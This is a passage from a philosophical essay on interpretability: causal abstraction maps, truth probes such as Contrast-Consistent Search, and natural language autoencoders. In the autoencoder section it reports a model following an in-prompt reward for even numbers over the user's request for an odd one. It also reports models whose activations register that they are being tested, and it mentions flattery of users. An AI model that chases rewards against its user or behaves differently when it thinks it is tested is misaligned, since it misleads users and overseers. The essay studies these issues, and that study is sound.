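The experiments on the pairs task used small networks with three hidden layers. Other experiments tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm for this second task has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

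| Network | Does the task? | Accuracy with the best non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained | yes | nearly perfect in every layer, for two of three algorithms |
| Small network, random weights | no | over 80% |
| All four language models, random weights | no | perfect |
| The two smaller language models, trained | no | lower than with random weights |
| The two larger language models, trained | yes | perfect or nearly so |

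The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it doesn't cover the networks that can't. Those networks can still reach high accuracy because the score includes runs with an intervention. In those runs, the inverse map sets the activations that the rest of the network receives, so the map can perform computations that the network cannot. A random network's high score is therefore evidence about the map, but little evidence about how the network works. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the smaller trained models did worse than their random counterparts because their activations come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes the information in them harder to extract.

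Even the non-linear maps failed to match one algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first object into an internal variable and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy for this "identity of first argument" algorithm stayed at around 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. To match it, the map has to recover the exact four numbers that describe the first object, not just whether two objects are the same.

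Looking for the cause, Sutter and colleagues found that the map reached over 99 per cent accuracy on its own training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but never exceeded 55 per cent when there were 1.28 million. The information was still in the network, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. But in the last hidden layer, the closest activation patterns that led to the same answer were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.09 for those that led to different answers. The map most likely failed because it was too small to separate so many nearly identical patterns.

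Geiger and colleagues consider such failures typical and remark that even reversible networks with several layers could not learn the required maps. They are right about this algorithm, but the maps in the table could be learned. The difficulty of finding gerrymandered maps is therefore a weak defence against triviality.

### Explanations that carry over to new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence for the word "implement". In their minimal sense, a network implements an algorithm if some translation, even a gerrymandered one, makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. They assume that causal explanations show how to manipulate and control things. The maps in the theorem do this by specifying what to change in the network to produce each effect that the algorithm predicts.

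Geiger and colleagues test this view on a hypothetical circuit for the pairs task. The circuit computes whether the left pair matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four objects at once. It never checks the right pair on its own, but we can define "right pair matches" as agreement between the circuit's two results. If the left pair matches and the final answer is no, for example, the right pair can't match. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results, although changing "left pair matches" alone requires replacing two of the circuit's mechanisms. Many people would deny that the circuit really works that way. Geiger and colleagues think this reluctance reflects what we expect of a good explanation, which implementation alone need not provide.

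They also ask for generalisation. We see only a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do with new inputs, or after further training. Suppose a child succeeds at the pairs task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the algorithm that checks each pair. We should then expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, we credited them with too general a method. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models, where Huang and others found in 2025 that locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helps to predict how a model will handle variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

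Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this proposal. They trained alignment maps for the largest Pythia model on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with entirely different names. For the model with random weights, even complex maps failed. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished two networks that had looked equally good before.

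Testing on unseen examples isn't enough if they resemble the training examples too closely. The maps for random networks passed such a test when only the sentences were new. The network's answers to new inputs don't depend on how we classify those inputs, and a gerrymandered account will often predict the wrong answers. I think this limits the force of the objection that what counts as the same task with new inputs depends on our classification, as with green and grue. But we can't use generalisation to choose between two algorithms that make the same predictions for every input and intervention we care about. Geiger and colleagues hold that good explanations suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them, so on their view part of the choice may depend on us.

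### Linear maps and naturalness

Most interpretability researchers avoid the theorem by considering only linear maps. This resembles Lewis's preference for natural properties, since both restrict which candidates count, or count most, when too many fit. The trade-off is also similar. More complex maps match the algorithm more accurately, just as less natural interpretations can make more sentences true. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. The dilemma in their title is that considering only linear maps may miss information that a network encodes in another way, but without a restriction almost every algorithm fits.

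A map is linear only relative to a choice of basic variables, much as green is simpler than grue only relative to a choice of basic colour words. We could describe a layer using variables for which the ordinary linear maps are no longer linear. But in a network there is a reason to treat activations as basic, because the next layer typically begins by multiplying them by constants and adding the results. A later neuron can therefore recover a linearly encoded variable in one step. Lewis had no comparable account of how speakers use the properties that are basic in physics.

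The argument for linear maps is not decisive, since networks also perform non-linear operations and can use several steps to recover a variable. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model encodes non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that do encode information non-linearly. Those networks learned to repeat sequences of symbols. They encode each symbol in the direction of a pattern of activations and the symbol's position in the pattern's size. Whether linear maps suffice is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of network.

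Researchers can check a restriction using networks they have trained to run a known algorithm. Sutter and colleagues did this with a task about three pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm checks whether the left and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and right pairs both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. Another checks whether the middle pair matches, separately checks whether at least one outer pair matches, and answers yes if both checks succeed. The researchers trained some networks to encode one algorithm's variables in the second layer, and other networks to encode the other algorithm's variables.

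| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Linear map, that algorithm | Linear map, its rival | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two joint checks | perfect | about 75% | nearly perfect |
| Middle pair by itself | perfect | about 65% | perfect |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, while non-linear maps made the two almost indistinguishable. This is good evidence that linear maps can reveal something about a network that unrestricted maps conceal. But the training favoured linear maps, because it assigned each variable to particular neurons, which is an especially simple linear encoding. A harder test would use networks whose algorithm is known but whose training did not constrain how they encode its variables. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy at the task, so even a linear map may perform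 part of the computation attributed to the network.

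## What a neural network's internal states are about

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones, and they label it the "truth feature". They are making two claims. The first is about the vehicle, the internal state or pattern that does the representing. Here, that is how far the activations lie along the direction. The second is about the content, or what the vehicle represents. Restricting alignment maps to linear ones helps with the first claim, because without some restriction almost any internal state or pattern could count as the vehicle. But researchers who agree on the direction may still disagree about its content. It might represent what most people would say, or what a character in the text thinks, if those happened to match the truth in every sentence tested.

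### A search for consistent answers

One way to look for beliefs in a network is to apply charity directly and search for an internal state that behaves as beliefs ought to. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called Contrast-Consistent Search, which uses neither correct answers nor the model's output. The method is meant to find what a model has learned even when its output is false, for example because it imitates common mistakes.

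1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the final word no longer separates the two groups.
3. Use a probe, a small function outside the model, to turn each version's activations into a probability that this version is true. The probe is linear except for a last step that squeezes its result between 0 and 1.
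4. Adjust the probe to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far its probabilities are from being consistent and confident.

If the probe gives the "Yes" version of a question the probability $p^+$ and the "No" version $p^-$, the loss for that question is

$$[\,p^+ - (1 - p^-)\,]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as those of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. The total loss is the average over all questions.

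Suppose the probe is given two questions, whether cats are mammals and whether 22 + 59 = 237. For the first, it gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1, so the loss is (0.9 − 0.9)² + 0.1² = 0.01. For the second, it gives "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.7, so the loss is (0.2 − 0.3)² + 0.2² = 0.05. The average loss is 0.03. Both terms are symmetric in $p^+$ and $p^-$, so swapping the two probabilities for either question leaves the loss unchanged.

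| Cats: $p^+$, $p^-$ | Sum: $p^+$, $p^-$ | Answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7 | yes, no | 0.03 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.2 | no, yes | 0.03 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2 | yes, yes | 0.03 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.7 | no, no | 0.03 |

Only the top row has both answers right. Burns and colleagues knew that the loss can't distinguish it from the row below, where every answer is reversed. In their tests they used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, and they suggested that conjunctions could in principle show which row is correct. The other two rows are more of a problem, because the probe gets one question right and the other wrong.

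The method still worked quite well. Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. On the five models that had not trained on most of the test material, the probes averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real question, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall, so the probe had evidently recovered something that the output did not reveal.

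### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the tie in the table is general. Let $h$ be any function that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and consider a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The first term of the loss is then $[h - h]^2 = 0$. The second is also 0, because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the minimum, whether $h$ records the correct answer to each question or only whether the question has an even number of letters. They also proved that, after a small correction to the loss, we can turn any probe into one that has the same loss and gives whatever answers we like.

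Under truth-based charity, isomorphic copies of an interpretation score equally well, but they all agree about which sentences are true. Probes with perfect scores can disagree even about that. With 100 yes-or-no questions, there are $2^{100}$ possible sets of answers, and each has a probe with a perfect score.

These theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that training will find them. Which probe training finds may depend on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and nothing guarantees that these will lead to a probe that detects knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to film reviews and running the search on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probe was supposed to detect whether a review was positive. In one experiment, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews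 fell to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, and many of the probes detected perfectly which word had been added.

In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general attitude to one topic but never gave her opinion on the specific example. Almost half the probes still learned to predict Alice's view on that topic.

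Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. A standard statistical technique that finds the direction of greatest variation, ignoring consistency, made similar predictions. With ordinary reviews the most prominent feature happens to be their tone, which explains the earlier success. Prominence selects among the candidates here much as naturalness was supposed to do for Lewis, but it sometimes selects the wrong one. Naturalness would not have helped with Alice either, since someone's opinion of a film is no less natural a property than the tone of a review. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attempts to protect the method against distracting features. According to the paper, Burns and colleagues had removed the most prominent difference, the final "Yes" or "No", and had assumed that the next most prominent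 one was knowledge.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a later method that uses a stronger form of coherence, searching for a set of labels that are both logically consistent and mutually predictable. Labels are mutually predictable when a pretrained model can infer each one from all the others. A pretrained model has learned to predict large amounts of text but has not been trained for the task at hand. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained using this method instead of human labels did about as well as one trained with human supervision.

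Mutual predictability excludes most of the $2^{100}$ sets of answers, because a model can't predict arbitrary labels from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that this helps because the pretrained model acts as a prior, ranking hypotheses by how likely they are before any labels come in. The model learned this ranking from an enormous sample of human writing, so the paper calls the method semi-supervised if that earlier training is counted. The ranking has the same role as standards of reasonableness in Lewis's principle of humanity. It favours "green" over "grue" because people write that way, although consistency doesn't require it. Alice's opinions would presumably be mutually predictable too, if she held them for intelligible reasons.

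### Activations put into words

Researchers have also begun to train language models to describe activations. The models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one example, a model has learned to make its user guess the word "tree" without using the word itself, and the oracle names it. But an oracle may reconstruct the text that the model was reading and answer from that, a problem *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. We then learn about the text but nothing about how the model processed it.

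To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need with a pair of models. The verbaliser turns an activation pattern $h$ into a short English description $V(h)$, and the reconstructor turns that description back into activations $R(V(h))$. Training rewards the pair for making $R(V(h))$ close to $h$. For three versions of Claude, the reconstructions captured between 60 and 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

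This score tells us nothing about what the words mean. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as exchanging "cat" and "cherry" throughout. Let a new verbaliser write $\sigma(V(h))$, and let a new reconstructor undo $\sigma$ before it does anything else. Then

$$R(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))) = R(V(h))$$

so the score is unchanged, although descriptions that mentioned cats now mention cherries. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, uses a relabelling of this kind to prove that no reconstruction score can certify what a reader will learn from the descriptions. It is Putnam's permutation argument applied to texts.

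In practice, the descriptions are in recognisable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of the text that preceded each activation pattern, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The words therefore start out with their ordinary reference, like the old terms Lewis kept when he defined new ones. Denamganaï looked for private codes between the two models by trying a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. For one of the two autoencoders tested, this reconstructor did as well as the one that had.

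The descriptions had a different weakness. Denamganaï asked judges to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. The score was 0 for a judge with mismatched evidence and 100 per cent for perfect ranking. A language model that read the transcript scored between 92 and 100 per cent. When it read the descriptions instead, it scored 12 per cent for one monitored model and about 25 per cent for the other. Yet the descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation an activation pattern came from. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out a state while describing it wrongly, and the reconstructor only needs to pick it out.

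A description of a passage about a Korean dynasty may name a king the passage never mentions. We can catch that mistake by reading the passage, but we have no similar way to check a claim about what the model believes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a verbaliser that describes a recipe as a text about dogs. The description is probably wrong about the underlying computation, but we can't rule out that it is right.

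The hardest case is when a model is described as believing that it is being tested, although its output doesn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that registers artificial prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would vary in the same way. Devitt and Sterelny raised the same problem about the word "cat", since a child's encounter with the cat Nana links the word to mammals as well as to cats. An internal state is likewise linked to everything that varies with the belief.

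Interventions narrow the range of possible interpretations. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but instructions in the prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the verbaliser's description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the change into activations and added it to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so the state influenced its choice of number. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and that the edit would have the same effect in each case.

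Descriptions can still be useful when their exact content is uncertain. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests in which the model Qwen3-8B had to infer facts about a text, such as an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. So the activations contained information that was missing from the model's direct answers.

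### When a matching structure is exploited

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper match distances between streets. Some philosophers hold that internal states represent in a similar way, through a structural correspondence. This is a pairing of internal states with outside things that preserves the relations among them. But if we can choose any relations we like, Newman's objection applies, and every system corresponds to everything with the right number of elements. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, which involves meeting two conditions.

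The first condition is causal sensitivity, meaning that the internal relation makes a difference to later processing. The colours of neurons may happen to match some pattern in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. The second is success relevance, meaning that the matching relation in the world helps explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its own patterns, the distances between asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches flies.

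Language models that have only processed text are a good test of the idea. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a system could never represent anything but text. The evidence against this includes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with a standard three-dimensional space of perceived colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark also found that linear probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of larger models.

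These findings establish a correspondence, but Iwan Williams points out that the model may be exploiting a different one. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in related contexts partly because the colours are alike, so word statistics share some of the colours' structure. A model that represented only how words occur together would still match the colours as a side effect.

Chen and colleagues went further in 2023 by changing models' activations. They trained a probe to recover the latitude and longitude of a city mentioned in a prompt, then pushed the activations away from the values that the probe associated with the city's true position. The models became significantly worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations toward those values helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their limit. This is good evidence that the models' answers causally depend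 on these activations. To show that the models use geography rather than word statistics, researchers would also have to adjust the activations to fit word statistics and find that this affects the answers less. Geography and word statistics differ in places. For example, writers may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studies individual things rather than places on a scale. A model has to register that "Obama" and "Barack Obama" can be the same man, and that "Georgia" can be a country or an American state. In Llama-2, the activations for the two Georgias are mixed together in the first layer and clearly separate by the eighth. The researchers interpret such clusters as evidence that models share some of the structure of the real world.

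However, this structure consists only of which mentions go together, and it stays the same if we pair the Obama cluster with Joe Biden and the Biden cluster with Obama. The pattern of sameness and difference therefore doesn't determine which man a cluster is about. We interpret the clusters correctly because we know which mentions produced them and whom those mentions refer to, and neither fact comes from the correspondence.

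### Matching text with images

Similarity has more structure than sameness, sometimes enough to recover the right pairing. An embedding represents each word or image as a list of numbers that gives its position in a space, so that similar items lie close together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that embeddings trained separately on text, images, sound and brain activity have much the same geometry.

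Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model with a language model without using any information about which images went with which words. They compared the similarities among images with the similarities among words and searched for the pairing that made the two agree best. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, the resulting classifier was right 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

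An example with three concepts shows why this is possible. Suppose that in the text embedding "cat" is 2 units from "dog" and 5 from "truck", and that "dog" is 4 from "truck". In the image embedding, three unlabelled groups of pictures, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, have these distances:

| | Text | | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 2 | $Y$–$Z$ | 2.1 |
| dog–truck | 4 | $X$–$Y$ | 4.2 |
| cat–truck | 5 | $X$–$Z$ | 5.1 |

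If we pair "cat" with $Z$, "dog" with $Y$ and "truck" with $X$, the distances differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.4. The other five pairings have totals between 2.0 and 6.2, so the best match is unique, and we found it without looking at any pictures.

Newman's theorem doesn't apply because the relation is already given on both sides. If we were free to define a new "distance" among the pictures, we could make any of the six pairings perfect. But training fixed the two sets of distances before anyone tried to match them, and nothing guaranteed that they would agree. With ten concepts there are 3,628,800 pairings, so a good match is a discovery. Ramidi and Scharp cite work by Roads and Love in which the right mapping stood out more clearly as the number of concepts grew.

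If two concepts had the same distances to everything else, exchanging them would still preserve the match between words and pictures, just as permuting the things in a symmetrical world does. Pairing words with pictures also doesn't show that either is about the world. Ramidi and Scharp use this point against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters, so the two embeddings match even though dragons don't exist. The common structure may come from reality, from the habits of people who write and draw, or from both.

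We can learn what the word "cat" is about by pairing it with the right group of pictures only if those pictures are already about cats. Photographs of cats are about cats because cats were in front of the camera. Structure can transfer content from one embedding to another, but here the content came from a causal link.

### Information, use and error

Jacqueline Harding, one of the philosophers who analysed implementation in terms of causal abstraction, proposed three conditions in 2023 for a network's internal state to represent a property:

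- The state carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information.
- The state can misrepresent, so that it sometimes indicates the property when the property is absent.

A network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello meets all three fairly well. As Chalmers describes the experiment, a probe could detect from the activations whether there was a black tile on a given square, so the activations carried that information. When the researchers changed the activations to those for a white tile, the network chose moves suited to a white tile, so it used the information. The changed activations indicated white although the tile was black, and we can call this an error because the ordinary games had already established what each state indicates.

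Information constrains interpretation in a way that charity doesn't, because it depends on what a state varies with, not on whether the resulting beliefs would be true or reasonable. It rules out the even-letters probe as a detector of truth, since that probe's output varies with spelling. But a state carries information about many things at once, so to separate truth from Alice's opinion, researchers have to find cases where the two differ, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

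Use goes beyond charity only when it means that changing a state changes what the network does, which we can test without assuming that the network is right about anything. Chalmers also includes a second principle of use, that a system wants something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. This is very close to Lewis's Rationalization and has the same gap, since Ann's choice of an umbrella fits it equally well if her beliefs and desires are about Napoleon's hats.

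Chalmers treats the possibility of error as a test that a theory of content must pass, not as something that helps to determine content. The principle of charity that maximises truth may fail this test, because it can reinterpret a mistaken state as being right about something else. Lewis objected to global descriptivism on similar grounds, insisting that a consistent theory can be false.

### A log of attitudes

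Even if we knew what every internal state represents, we might not know what a system believes or wants. The states that represent killing and humans could both be active whether the system is working out how to kill humans or how to avoid killing them. Identifying a complete proposition is not enough either, because we also need to know whether the system believes that an earthquake has happened, for example, or has an earthquake as its goal. Chalmers therefore argues for what he calls propositional interpretability, which tries to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as belief, desire and credence.

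Chalmers sets a practical challenge called thought logging, in which a second system would take the computational facts about a network, with relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the network's attitudes. The log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. Lewis had already suggested a format for Karl's case, listing the attitude, its strength, the time and a sentence that expresses its content. Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for AI systems because we can inspect nearly all of their internal workings.

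Current methods produce only fragments of such a log. Researchers have to train a probe on examples whose truth value they already know, usually for one proposition at a time. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into millions of candidate features. Many of these respond to a single topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but most of those correspond to concepts rather than propositions. Chalmers adds that a feature active whenever a model flatters its user needn't be a concept of flattery, since people can flatter without thinking about flattery. Some models write out their reasoning in sentences, which are easy to log but often misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

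Editing a model also shows that a stored "fact" can be narrower than a belief. Meng and colleagues changed a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But models edited this way do not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". If the edited state were a belief, we would expect it to affect prompts that start from Rome as well as prompts that start from the tower.

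Chalmers speaks of generalised attitudes, which need not involve a mind. A thermostat, for example, has a goal in this sense and can register a temperature. This lower standard makes attitudes easier to find, but it doesn't settle what they are about. Chalmers expects that settling this will require both information, which works best for perception, and use, which works better for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy.

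### What a language model believes and wants

Interpretationists hold that a language model has beliefs as long as ascribing them makes good sense of its behaviour. Chalmers cites work on what this implies for language models by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, and by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald. Lederman and Mahowald consider cases in which a model invents a name for something new, so the name can't inherit its reference from earlier human use. A simple explanation of the reference would be that the model intended to name that thing, and an interpretationist can accept that it did. Lederman and Mahowald stress that on this view even very simple creatures may have beliefs, so the conclusion that a model has such intentions implies nothing about whether it is conscious.

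Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the opposite conclusion. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that every word has countless possible interpretations, so every word needs intentions of some kind to give it a meaning. In their view, language models lack such intentions because of how the models are trained and process information. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the models' output has no meaning, though people can still learn things from it.

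An interpretationist will deny that models lack these intentions. Suppose a model writes the sentence about the bat, then advises us to put on gloves and wait for dusk before opening the window. The advice makes much better sense if we ascribe to the model an intention to write about an animal. This is a reasonable way to choose between two meanings that lead to different advice, but it doesn't help us choose between permuted interpretations, which leave the truth conditions of every sentence unchanged.

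A rival interpretation can also change the truth conditions and still fit the output. When a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", we can suppose that it wants to name the capital and believes that Warsaw is the capital, or that it wants to produce the most likely next word and believes that "Warsaw" is the most likely. Either combination makes the output rational because, as in the umbrella case, the change in the belief makes up for the change in the desire.

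Iwan Williams would choose between them by looking at the model's training, since he thinks a system's task is whatever its history reinforced. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard about it. For a model trained only to predict text, "Warsaw" would still be a success, because people would go on writing it. But many models are trained further, with human raters rewarding answers for being helpful and true. Williams argues that the task of these models includes getting the facts right, so "Warsaw" would now be a mistake.

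This goes beyond charity, because two models could produce the same sentences and differ in what counts as success for them. It doesn't quite single out truth, however, because raters reward answers that seem true to them, and raters who had not heard about Kraków would go on rewarding "Warsaw". If their errors are systematic, training reinforces agreement with the raters just as much as it reinforces truth. A direction produced by such training might therefore represent either one. To find out which, researchers would need questions that the raters got wrong and whose answers the model could learn in some other way.
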